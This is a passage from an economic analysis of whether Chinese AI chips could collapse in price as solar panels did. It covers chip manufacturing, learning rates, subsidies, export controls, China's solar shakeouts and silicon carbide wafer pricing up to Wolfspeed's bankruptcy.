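# Could AI chips fall in price as solar panels did? Chinese chipmaking, subsidy and export controls

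## The argument from solar panels to AI chips

AI chips are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Data centres use them by the thousand, and the best ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The leading seller is the American company Nvidia, which relies on factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China has its own chip designers, the largest of which is the electronics group Huawei. The Chinese government treats independence from foreign chips as a national goal.

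Solar panels were expensive until Chinese manufacturers made them a cheap commodity through large scale, state support and fierce competition. Some people expect China to do the same to AI chips, but in late 2026 Chinese AI chips are scarce and their prices are rising. Supporters of the comparison have to explain why prices have not fallen yet, while critics have to explain why China's record in other industries does not carry over to chips.

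### Making an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean either a die (a single piece of silicon with circuits on it) or the finished device (a package of several dies and memory). Customers buy the package, so the price of an AI chip is the price of the package.

A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei plans a chip's circuits and usually hands manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC pioneered this business. Ben Thompson's 2022 Stratechery essay *Chips and China* describes how the arrangement let small design firms enter the industry, including Nvidia, which started in 1993 with only $20 million and never owned a factory. TSMC makes Nvidia's dies, and it made Huawei's until US rules ended the relationship. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. It is also building its own factories, according to the chip research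 firm SemiAnalysis.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds up the circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines add or remove material to match the pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so the light source largely determines which process node, or generation of chipmaking technology, a foundry can reach. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the densest chips require, use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts and cost about $120 million when Thompson wrote. Most of the other tools come from a few firms, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

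The manufacturer cuts the finished wafer into dies and throws away the ones that do not work. The share that works is called the yield. Flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of flaws per unit of area. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, thinks this is why Huawei went from dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to dies of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. With an invented rate of 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work and about 45% of the smaller ones.

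These logic dies do the arithmetic, but they need a very fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are the established makers, and China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is now expanding its output. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, puts memory at half the cost of an AI chip.

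The last stage is advanced packaging. The packager places the logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring, which carries data between them. Lithography limits a single logic die to about 850 square millimetres, so designers also use packaging to fit more silicon into one device. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they can waste every good part in the package.

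### Cost, price and the learning rate

Thompson compares chips with software because a factory costs an enormous sum to build, while each additional chip costs very little. The average cost of a chip therefore depends heavily on how many the factory makes. TSMC still runs a plant from 1990, and almost all the revenue from that plant is profit because TSMC paid off the machines long ago.

Manufacturers also get better with practice. They trace the causes of defects, run machines faster and waste less material. The usual way to express this is the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative output (everything the industry has ever made) doubles. If r is the learning rate and n the number of doublings, then

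cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

If a hypothetical device costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%, it will cost $80 at 2,000 devices, $64 at 4,000, about $51 at 8,000 and about $41 at 16,000. That 59% cut takes four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise in total output. A young industry gets through four doublings quickly. An industry that makes the same number of devices every year takes longer over each doubling than the last, so fast learning depends on fast growth. The learning rate also describes the past and may not hold in the future. Researchers often have to calculate it from prices, because companies keep their costs secret, and prices also change for reasons unrelated to learning.

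The difference between cost and price matters for AI chips because they sell for far more than they cost to make. Making cost is what the manufacturer spends on each unit, selling price is what the customer pays, and gross margin is the share of the price left after the making cost. In solar, by contrast, the price has dropped below what many producers need to survive. *China's solar slump deepens* (Huang, 2026) describes three straight years of losses across much of the Chinese supply chain.

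Patel's figures for renting computing power show that price can differ widely from cost. An H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, costs a data centre company about $1.40 an hour to install and run over five years. If newer, better chips were plentiful, the H100's rent would fall, and Patel works through a case in which it would be worth $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, AI companies signed contracts in 2026 at up to $2.40 an hour. Running costs had not risen, but buyers could not get enough of the better chips, and an H100 earned more running the AI models of 2026 than it had running earlier ones.

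A chip with a lower price can also cost more per unit of computing. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 can do 13.5 thousand trillion low-precision calculations per second and the 950DT only 2 thousand trillion, so a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much computing from Nvidia. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reaches the logic dies) per dollar, and for some work that is the better measure. Buyers also need fewer chips if each one is more powerful. A December commentary in Fortune (2025) uses this to argue against export controls, on the grounds that advanced chips do no more than make AI cheaper and China can cut its costs in other ways.

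Epoch AI adds up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power according to published specifications. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but that they will have less than 4% of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's. The measure ignores memory and software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to be lower than the measure implies.

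A price collapse here means a fall of well over half in the price of a given amount of computing within a few years, beyond the existing trend. Computing already gets cheaper with each generation of chips. In Patel's account, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%, so the price of each unit of computing falls by between a third and three-fifths per generation. A Chinese entrant would have to cut prices faster than that. Silicon carbide, a material for high-voltage electronics, is an example of a collapse. A standard wafer cost $1,500 from the market leader, Wolfspeed, and two years later Chinese suppliers were offering them for $500 or less, according to a buyer in KrASIA's *Global tech industry braces for "China shock" in mature chips*.

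### The five conditions

The argument that AI chips could fall in price as solar panels did is based on five features of the solar industry: state support, equipment that manufacturers could buy or build, unit costs that fell with output, a product that buyers treat as interchangeable, and a surplus that reached buyers abroad.

Without state support, companies stop adding factories when profits disappear, and the price settles near cost. Subsidy lets them keep building into overcapacity, where factories can make far more than buyers will take at prices that cover cost. In congressional testimony that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats published, the historian Chris Miller said that only China's campaigns in solar panels and electric cars rival its chip subsidies, though he was discussing simpler chips than Nvidia's. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *China Trends #24*, a study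 of Chinese policy debates, report that many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as "intentional inefficiency", in which provinces back rival firms, most of them fail, and the survivors are strong enough to compete worldwide. Beijing also guarantees customers for domestic AI chips, which it has required state-funded data centres to use since November 2025. However, an August report in Fortune (2025) describes officials who wanted to keep AI from repeating the overcapacity in electric vehicles.

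Subsidies can raise output only if foreign firms will sell the machines or domestic firms can make them. Thompson points out that open trade let China buy precision machinery abroad, so it did not need to learn how to build it. China can no longer buy the machines for advanced chips this way, so it would have to reproduce the work of ASML and its suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

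For a low price to last, unit costs have to fall. If each extra chip costs as much as the one before, a price war just transfers public money to customers, and it ends when the government stops funding it. Chinese foundries may increase volume while their chips stay expensive to make, because they discard too many dies or need several passes to print one layer. Money can pay for bad yields, as Thompson says, but it does not by itself improve them.

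Buyers also have to be willing to switch. Solar installers can replace one brand of panel with another at little cost, so they have every reason to buy the cheapest. People running AI models have software written for particular hardware, and Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's. *Why Nvidia, Not Solar, Has a Place in the Sun* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), a column by David Fickling, shows how valuable protection from competition can be. After the United States doubled its tariffs on Chinese panels, the American manufacturer First Solar was worth more on the stock market than three of the largest Chinese makers combined, even though its capacity to produce cells was less than one-eighteenth of theirs. Fickling attributes Nvidia's profits to protection too, in its case by intellectual property law.

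First Solar's position also shows that a surplus lowers prices only in countries that let it in. China has enough solar capacity to meet its projected home demand five to eight times over, according to Sorensen in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes the same argument about Chinese technology in general: if the rich democracies shut it out, China's scale becomes stranded excess capacity. China does not yet have a surplus of AI chips, but at least one forecast, from the brokerage Bernstein and reported by Wccftech, puts one as early as 2028.

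### Who accepts the comparison

Charles Shi, a chip analyst at the asset manager Needham, told reporters that the semiconductor industry must prepare for the "China shock" that hit solar power, KrASIA reported. He was referring to mature-node chips, which are made with older processes. TechInsights' *China's IC Market Flooding* draws the same parallel for the same kind of chip. In 2022, Thompson extended the argument to more advanced chips. He thought China might one day undercut American chip firms as it had in labour-intensive industries, partly because the sanctions had given it a reason to build what it would otherwise have bought.

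The boldest version of the argument for AI chips is Bizety's *The $1,000 High-End GPU in 2031* (2025), an unsigned blog post that imagines a $1,000 Chinese equivalent of an Nvidia chip priced at $30,000 to $40,000. The post doesn't estimate what the chip would cost to make. At the 73% gross margin it attributes to Nvidia, a $30,000 chip costs about $8,000 to make. Reducing that to $1,000 at a 20% learning rate would take more than nine doublings of cumulative output, an increase of over 600 times. Better designs would reduce the output needed, but production experience alone is unlikely to bring the cost down that far by 2031.

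On the other side, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its export controls. He debated the solar analogy with the podcast host Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Schneider objects that the United States had barely any solar manufacturers when China entered the industry, whereas Huawei and SMIC face Nvidia and TSMC, which have the world's capital behind them. McGuire objects that China cannot obtain chipmaking tools, which makes this "the single hardest thing on earth for them to indigenize".

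McGuire's objection is the stronger one, because a missing machine is harder to get around than the money behind Nvidia. That money protects Nvidia less than it seems to, since rich incumbents with high margins leave a lot of room for a cheaper rival. But China may not always lack the machine. Patel thinks that if AI progress is slow enough, China will have time to build a complete supply chain of its own and outgrow the West.

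Duchâtel and colleagues note that semiconductors are the only one of the ten industries in the "Made in China 2025" plan in which the government missed its targets. Sceptics attribute this to the export controls, while believers say that China is merely late.

Evidence on who is right has to come from particular products, starting with solar panels. Next are silicon carbide wafers and mature-node chips, where Chinese firms expanded in areas that American controls had largely left alone. Prices have already collapsed for at least some products in both, so it is possible to see which of the five conditions caused the collapse. The AI chip can then be analysed in the same way, by looking at Nvidia's costs and prices, the memory, the logic dies that SMIC can print without EUV machines, Huawei's finished chips, and the export rules that determine which equipment China can buy.

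## How Chinese solar panels became cheap

A solar panel, which the industry calls a module, is a set of silicon cells behind glass that turns sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers refine silicon to a very high purity (polysilicon), slice blocks of it into wafers, and coat each wafer and print metal contacts on it to make a cell. They then wire several dozen cells together into a module. Buyers compare modules by price per watt, the price divided by the power the module produces in full sun.

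### Prices since the 1950s

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $1,865 in 2019 dollars, according to the World Economic Forum's *Explained* (2020). At that price a modern 320-watt rooftop panel would have cost about $600,000. The price per watt had fallen to $106 by 1976 and to $0.38 by 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. Between 1976 and 2019 the world's installed solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000 megawatts.

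Solar capacity grew about 1.9 million times between 1976 and 2019, which is nearly 21 doublings. The 2019 price was 0.36% of the 1976 price, so the price fell by about 24% on average with each doubling. Most estimates of this learning rate are closer to 20%, including Our World in Data's own. The difference adds up over so many doublings, and at exactly 20% the 2019 price would have been about $1.00.

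Solar also started so small that its first ten doublings brought the world total to only about 300 megawatts, roughly the size of one large solar farm today. Companies already make AI chips by the million, so doubling chip output is a much bigger undertaking.

Panel prices kept falling after 2019. *Government support in the solar and wind value chains* (2024), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts the average price charged by large manufacturers at about $3.90 per watt in 2005, $0.28 in 2019 and $0.20 in 2023, without adjusting for inflation. In June 2026, panels in China cost 0.71 to 0.75 yuan per watt, or about 11 US cents, according to *China's Crowded Solar Industry Pivots to New Areas of Growth* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Energy Connects.

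Learning can't account for all of that last drop, from $0.28 to $0.11. At a 20% learning rate, it would take just over four doublings of installed panels, to more than 10,000 gigawatts by 2026. World production only passed 500 gigawatts a year in 2023. The two prices come from different series, so the calculation is rough, but that can't explain so large a shortfall. Prices after 2019 fell well below the trend, for reasons given later in this history.

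### Where the savings came from

A learning rate records how fast prices fell without explaining the cause. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, looked for causes by writing an equation for the cost of a module and following each term over time:

cost per watt = α / (σ × A × η × y) × [A × v × ρ × p + c × A + p₀ × (K / K₀)^(−0.27)]

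The bracket gives the cost of each cell as the sum of three parts. The cost of silicon is the area of the wafer (A) times the silicon used per unit of area (v), its density (ρ) and its price (p). All the other materials, such as glass and silver paste, cost c per unit of area. Labour, electricity, upkeep and machinery cost p₀ per cell in a factory of standard size (K₀) and less in a factory with a larger output (K). With an exponent of −0.27, a factory with ten times the output spends 46% less on them per cell. The fraction in front of the bracket converts cost per cell into cost per watt, using the strength of sunlight (σ), the share of the module that the cells cover (α), the share of the light that the module turns into power (η) and the yield (y).

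Kavlak and colleagues filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a watt cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 to make, in 2015 dollars. To find how much of the fall each variable caused, they multiplied the average cost over the period by the natural logarithm of the change in that variable. Efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, and ln(13/8) is 0.486. The average cost in those years was about $12.30 (they use a logarithmic average, so that the separate contributions add up to the whole fall). Higher efficiency therefore saved about $6 of the $25 fall, or 24%. The same calculation for the other variables gives these shares:

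| Cause of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per unit of area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

In the first period the savings came from many places, and most of them needed engineers to improve the product. In the second period, when Chinese manufacturers rose, larger factories became the main source of savings. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Yield, which is a serious problem for large AI dies, contributed little to the savings because it was already 75% in 1980. It reached 95% by 2012.

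Kavlak and colleagues then sorted the savings by the kind of activity behind them. They credit research and development with 59% of the fall from 1980 to 2012, and larger factories and bulk buying with 22%. Learning by doing, meaning the small improvements workers make by repeating the same process, gets 7%. These shares depend partly on judgement. For instance, the team split the savings on materials evenly between research and scale because they had no data to separate the two. Still, the small share for learning by doing means the term "learning rate" can mislead. Most of what it measures in solar is research and bigger factories, so a chipmaker can't expect the same gains just from running the same line for longer.

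Some of the savings came from the chip industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar firms mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected as not pure enough, and they borrowed chipmakers' methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that other industries contributed at most 23% of the cost reduction.

Gregory Nemet, who pioneered this way of splitting up the costs in 2006, attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% in the table. He assumed that every cost shrinks as the factory grows. Kavlak and colleagues applied that only to costs other than materials, which made up 69% of the cost in 1980. Their assumption seems better, since a bigger factory still needs the same amount of glass for each panel, although it may pay less for it. Both studies found that learning by doing had a limited effect.

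The solar cell researcher Martin Green objects to this whole approach. His paper *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) argues that it misses the chance meetings of people and events without which panels would probably still be expensive. One such person was Shi Zhengrong, who took a doctorate under Green in Australia and returned to China to found Suntech, the country's first big panel maker. Green is right that an equation can't show whether the industry would have taken off without people like Shi, but it can show which changes made panels cheaper after the industry took off.

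The cost of solar panels fell by 96% between 1980 and 2012. Manufacturers had little profit to give up, so cutting margins could not plausibly have lowered prices by that much. Nvidia's margins are high, so cutting them could lower the price of AI chips.

### How much was subsidy?

Governments can subsidise the people who buy panels or the companies that make them. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that all countries' policies to increase demand caused about 60% of the fall in cost, because a growing market led companies to do research and build larger factories. They assume that private companies did half of the research. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would be about a third.

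The best evidence on Chinese subsidies to manufacturers comes from *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025), which used a database of Chinese laws and regulations to identify 78 solar subsidies that city governments introduced from 2007 onwards. Of these, 61 paid for installing panels, 27 for making them and 12 for innovation, with some covering more than one. The city of Hefei, for example, offered 12% of the cost of a new production line.

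Cities that subsidise solar may differ in other ways from those that don't, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared each set of subsidising cities with a weighted mix of cities that never adopted a subsidy. They chose the weights so that solar activity in the two groups had moved in parallel before the subsidies began. Afterwards, solar firms in the subsidising cities filed about 64% more patents, and the number of firms rose by about 21%. These gains lasted at least 13 years. Subsidies for making panels had large effects, while subsidies for installing them had no clear effect on local manufacturers, presumably because buyers could get panels from another city.

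Banares-Sanchez and colleagues checked whether those cities had only taken business from their neighbours. By July 2026 they were reporting that a subsidy in one city also raised patenting in neighbouring cities. In their model of the national industry, prices fell by about 50% between 2006 and 2020 with the city subsidies and by 25% without them, so they attribute about half of the fall to the subsidies.

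That result needs care, because the price halves only once in the model, while real panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, which is about three and a half halvings. Subsidies may explain half of the fall in the model, but the model doesn't reproduce most of the real fall. The comparison between cities is more reliable, and it shows that local subsidies created manufacturers and patents that would not otherwise have existed.

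The OECD used company accounts to add up the grants, tax breaks and below-market loans received by 24 solar manufacturers, which together shipped more than 80% of the world's modules in recent years. Its updated total is nearly 3.2% of the firms' revenue between 2005 and 2024, the highest of 15 industries, which averaged 0.9%. Much of the support in China is easy to overlook. A company with official "high and new technology" status pays 15% corporate tax instead of 25%. Many companies also pay suppliers with bank acceptances, which are promises by a bank to pay later. European investigators found that Chinese banks charged about 0.05% of the value for these. The OECD's total excludes cheap land and the benefit of buying subsidised aluminium and polysilicon.

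A subsidy of 3.2% can't directly explain a 90% fall in price, because panels would have been only about 3% cheaper even if the companies had passed all of it on to customers. The OECD instead blames the overcapacity that support made possible. Its best evidence is that factories ran at more than 80% of capacity in 2019 but only about 65% from 2021 to 2023.

The OECD also doubts that scale explains the earlier fall, because prices dropped sharply between 2008 and 2017 while the biggest growth in shipments came later. This argument is weaker, because costs fall with each doubling of production, and an industry that made 1.5 gigawatts in 2005 could double its output many times before its shipments became large.

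The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kavlak and colleagues study costs up to 2012, so their results can't reflect companies selling at a loss in 2024. The OECD studies prices, which include those losses. Together, they suggest that research and larger factories, both funded in good part by public money, caused most of the long-run fall in price, and that overcapacity explains much of the drop since 2019.

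China also subsidises its chip industry. Semiconductors are among the five most subsidised of the 15 industries the OECD studied. The OECD estimates that subsidies explain almost 60% of the global market share that Chinese firms gained across all 15, compared with 22% for growing firms of all nationalities.

### Foreign customers and foreign machines

Foreign electricity customers and taxpayers, through subsidies, paid for much of the growth that made Chinese solar factories large. In the 2000s the biggest markets were Germany, Japan, Spain and the United States. Several of these had feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner of a solar panel a good price for its electricity. Chinese manufacturers exported nearly everything they made, and their shipments surged between 2005 and 2007. China did not introduce a national feed-in tariff until 2011.

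China's solar industry first grew as an export business backed by local governments, without a plan from Beijing, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. During the 2009 financial crisis, European countries began to withdraw their subsidies. The central government stepped in only then, creating a domestic market to save an industry that had become too big to abandon.

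Chinese firms could also buy their machines abroad. In the 2000s, German, Swiss, Italian and American suppliers sold complete production lines to anyone who could pay, often with installation and training. A newcomer with a bank loan could start with much the same equipment as an established German or Japanese manufacturer. Chinese engineering companies then copied or redesigned the simpler machines and sold them for less. During the 2010s they moved on to the more complex ones, and most new Chinese factories now use Chinese equipment. The cheaper machines lowered the cost of new factories, which made further expansion easier to finance.

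Solar equipment could be copied because it doesn't have to be very precise. Cell makers print the metal contacts by pushing silver paste through a patterned screen, much like printing a T-shirt. The lines are a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, roughly a thousand times wider than the finest features on an AI chip. The wafers are cut with wire saws, which Applied Materials used to sell alongside its chipmaking tools.

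The suppliers did badly in the end. Meyer Burger, a Swiss company, sold production equipment to the solar industry for years before it began making its own panels. It closed its main German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025, according to *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

Western governments responded to the competition by taxing imported panels. The OECD counted 35 anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar and wind equipment in August 2024, up from none in 2011. These duties made it harder for Chinese firms to sell panels but did not stop them from buying panel-making machines. The export controls on advanced chips also cover chipmaking machines.

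### The first shakeout, 2011 to 2013

Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily in 2009 and 2010 to expand for customers in Europe and the United States, who took about 90% of their output. This left them very vulnerable when the eurozone debt crisis of 2011 led European governments to cut solar subsidies. The United States imposed anti-dumping duties in 2012, the European Union opened its own investigation, and hundreds of Chinese solar firms shut down, according to CSIS.

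The best-known failures came in 2013. Suntech, recently the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in March, and LDK, a big wafer producer, also collapsed. Both had close ties with their home cities, Wuxi and Xinyu, and local support had helped them grow very large, but it could not replace the lost customers. Another Chinese solar firm, Shunfeng, bought Suntech's main business out of bankruptcy and kept it running, so although the owners and lenders lost their money, the capacity stayed in the market.

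Beijing then replaced the missing demand by setting ambitious targets for installing panels at home. It also settled the dispute with the European Union through a deal in which exporters agreed to a minimum price. By 2013–14 China was the world's largest market for solar panels. The polysilicon glut lasted for years because China expanded capacity twice as fast as the rest of the world between 2010 and 2015.

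The surviving firms were stronger. Many had suffered when polysilicon prices jumped in 2008 and had begun to make their own. Cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia helped, since refining silicon takes a lot of electricity. In 2005 more than 80% of the manufacturers that the OECD follows worked in only one stage of production, but by 2023 more than half worked in three or more. China made about half of the world's modules in 2010. In 2024 it made 86.4% of the modules, 92.3% of the cells, 96.6% of the wafers and 93.2% of the polysilicon, according to industry association figures that CSIS reports.

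The closest parallel for chips is China's rescue of its solar manufacturers. When foreign demand failed, China could create a market for panels at home because it had plenty of land and a growing need for electricity. Beijing has started to do something similar for AI chips by telling data centres to buy Chinese ones. But such a market lowers prices only if factories can meet the demand, which solar manufacturers could do many times over.

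### The second shakeout, 2023 to 2026

In 2020 China promised that its carbon emissions would peak by 2030 and reach net zero by 2060. Local governments competed to attract solar factories with land, tax breaks and loans. Companies from unrelated industries joined in, as the panel maker JA Solar complained in its 2023 annual report. By 2024 the world could make more than twice as many panels as it installed. The glut has barely shrunk since. *Powering the AI race* (September 2026), an article in the Beijing business school magazine CKGSB Knowledge, put China's capacity alone at nearly twice what the world installs in a year.

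CSIS reports that module prices fell by half in 2023 and by another 25% in 2024. The price of polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, and then by another 40%. The five largest companies cut more than 30% of their staff in 2024, and over 40 smaller ones went bankrupt, were sold or left the business.

Only part of this price fall came from better technology. Chinese cells of the latest mass-produced type converted 25.4% of sunlight into electricity in 2024, up from 21.8% for the type that was standard in 2018. If a panel cost the same to make, that improvement would lower the cost per watt by about 14%, but the price fell several times as much. According to the OECD, the average price in 2024 was too low to cover the combined running costs, machine wear and loan interest of several Chinese firms.

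Companies kept building factories partly because new cell designs made the old ones obsolete. TOPCon, the newer design, went from 8% to 70% of the market in three years. Firms had to keep investing or be left with an obsolete product, but their investment made the glut worse. Loans and local support helped many of them survive the three years of losses that Huang describes.

Manufacturers elsewhere suffered more. Panels made in Europe, India and the United States often cost 50% to 100% more than imported ones, according to CSIS, and some of their makers failed despite receiving subsidies. Norwegian Crystals, which supplied silicon ingots, went bankrupt in 2023.

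The surplus reached buyers outside China, as the fifth condition requires, though they did not all benefit equally. American tariffs and a law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang have largely shut Chinese panels out of the United States, one of the richest markets in the world. The European Union remains the biggest export market for modules by value, but its share is falling, and Asian and Middle Eastern countries are buying more.

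### Beijing's campaign against involution

The Chinese government calls this kind of competition "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning a contest in which everyone works harder and nobody gains. CSIS notes that officials prefer the word to "overcapacity", which foreign governments use when they complain about Chinese exports. As early as 2009, Beijing issued guidelines against "blind expansion" in polysilicon and told banks to lend less to the sector, but capacity kept growing.

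The latest campaign has gone further. In July 2024 the industry ministry drafted rules to discourage solar projects that only add capacity. In 2025 the largest polysilicon producers planned a fund to buy and close roughly a third of the industry's inefficient capacity, and they set it up in December with 3 billion yuan (about $440 million). Officials also inspected the energy use of 41 polysilicon companies. Late in the year they threatened to ban exports by firms that copied patented designs and to bar those firms from selling to state-owned utilities.

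In June 2026 Energy Connects reported that the campaign's attempts to limit output and set a minimum price had so far failed to remove the excess capacity or bring prices back up. Polysilicon producers expected to make 91,000 tonnes that month, but wafer makers needed only about 87,000. Zhu Gongshan, the chairman of the solar group GCL, told a conference in Shanghai that "fighting in the mud leaves no winner". Many firms at the conference were moving into batteries instead. Shi Zhengrong, whose own company failed in the first shakeout, said the rush into batteries made him "a bit scared".

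The campaign is difficult because local governments have different interests from Beijing. Their officials win promotion partly through local growth, and a closed factory means lost jobs and unpaid loans. Governments below the national level issued 84% of the 770,000 Chinese industrial policy documents examined in research cited by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. Each company also has a reason to wait, since it would gain if the others closed their factories first.

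If Beijing succeeds in ending the glut it helped to create, panels will become more expensive. At the June 2026 price of 11 cents a watt, much of the industry was losing money. Anyone who treats that price as the natural result of Chinese manufacturing, and expects the same for chips, is assuming that somebody will keep paying for the losses.

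## Silicon carbide wafers and older-generation chips

Like solar firms before them, Chinese makers of silicon carbide wafers and mature-node chips could get most of the machines they needed. Silicon carbide prices have collapsed much as solar prices did. Mature-node chip prices fell far less in 2024 and rose again in 2026.

### What the wafers are for

Silicon carbide, a hard compound of silicon and carbon, withstands higher voltages and temperatures than ordinary silicon, so manufacturers use it for power semiconductors, the switches that control and convert electric current. *Power SiC momentum builds as the global supply chain evolves*, by the market research firm Yole Group, ranks electric cars first among the uses, especially the inverter that feeds current from the battery to the motor. Solar farms, power grids and data-centre power supplies also use these devices.

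The wafer, or substrate, is the blank disc on which other companies build the devices. Suppliers grow a crystal, slice it, then grind and polish the slices. Because the wafer has no circuits on it, it has more in common with a solar wafer than with an AI chip. The standard wafer is six inches across, and this size still makes up more than 90% of shipments, according to the *Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of SICC, the largest Chinese supplier. An eight-inch wafer holds nearly twice as many devices.

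### How far prices fell

The figures of $1,500 and $500 in KrASIA came from a sales director at a German chip-equipment maker, who was comparing Wolfspeed's old price with a Chinese rival's new one. The difference therefore reflects both a fall in market prices and the lower prices of Chinese suppliers. The trade site SemiMedia reported that in the third quarter of 2024 leading Chinese firms charged less than $500 for a six-inch wafer and foreign firms charged up to $850. On those figures, foreign firms' prices were about 43% below Wolfspeed's old price, and Chinese firms' prices were roughly 40% lower again.

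Dozens of Chinese companies were competing by then. Guangzhou Summit Crystal offered the $500 wafers, while TankeBlue, which supplies the German chipmaker Infineon, charged about $800. The published accounts of SICC, founded in Shandong in 2010, show how the price war affected one supplier. The costs and profits below come from SICC's own results, and the sales volume and average price come from *1Q26 毛利率由负转正至 19.12%，全球市占率持续提升* (叶, 胡 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the Chinese brokerage Guosen Securities.

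| SICC | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | 361,200 | 633,300 |
| Average price per wafer | 4,080 yuan | 1,934 yuan |
| Total cost of sales | 1,333 million yuan | 1,323 million yuan |
| Gross margin | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Profit or loss | 179 million yuan | −208 million yuan |

The average price fell by 53% in one year, from about $570 to about $270. The average includes some eight-inch wafers, which cost more, so the typical six-inch wafer probably sold for less than $270.

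SICC sold 75% more wafers in 2025 while its total costs barely changed, so its cost per wafer fell by roughly 40%. This figure is approximate because the total includes some other products. More than half of the price cut therefore came from cheaper production, and the rest came out of SICC's margin. SICC spread almost the same depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its buildings and machines, over many more wafers. It also attributes the lower cost to better yields and improvements in growing and slicing crystals.

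Eight-inch silicon carbide wafers became cheaper before anyone was making many of them. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that Chinese suppliers quoted $3,000 to $4,000 at the end of 2023 and about $1,500 in the autumn of 2024. The wafers were still in trial production, so experience and scale can't explain much of that fall. Competition explains it better, since more than ten Chinese companies were already sending out samples or making small batches, according to TrendForce (2024).

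Some Chinese firms bought eight-inch machines before they could make good eight-inch wafers. Two executives told KrASIA that these firms cut the wafers down to six inches, keeping the centre, where there are fewer defects. This wastes about 44% of each wafer's area, which a company would be unlikely to accept unless it put market share ahead of profit.

### Wolfspeed's bankruptcy

Wolfspeed, an American company, had long led the market in silicon carbide wafers. In 2024 it still had 33.7% of the market, against 17.3% for TankeBlue and 17.1% for SICC, according to TrendForce figures in *The End of an Era?*, a blog post by the wafer seller XKH Semitech. By 2025 SICC led the world market with 27.6%, and it had just over half of the small market for eight-inch wafers.

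By February 2025 Wolfspeed's shares had lost more than 96% of their 2021 value and its chief executive, Gregg Lowe, had left. Tom's Hardware's *China's mature chips to make up 28% of world production, creating oversupply* put Wolfspeed's job cuts at 20% of staff. The company went into bankruptcy protection later that year. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker with a $2.1 billion wafer supply agreement with Wolfspeed, gave up its plans for silicon carbide in electric cars, according to XKH Semitech.

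Chinese competition was only part of the reason Wolfspeed failed. The company had expected fast growth in electric cars and built factories for it. Then carmakers cut production and delayed their chip orders, TrendForce reported, citing Reuters. In late 2024 Wolfspeed's eight-inch production ran at only 25% of capacity. Yao and Li, in *China's SiC surge leaves Wolfspeed struggling beyond bankruptcy*, also reported weak yields in its eight-inch devices, a problem that leaving bankruptcy would not solve.

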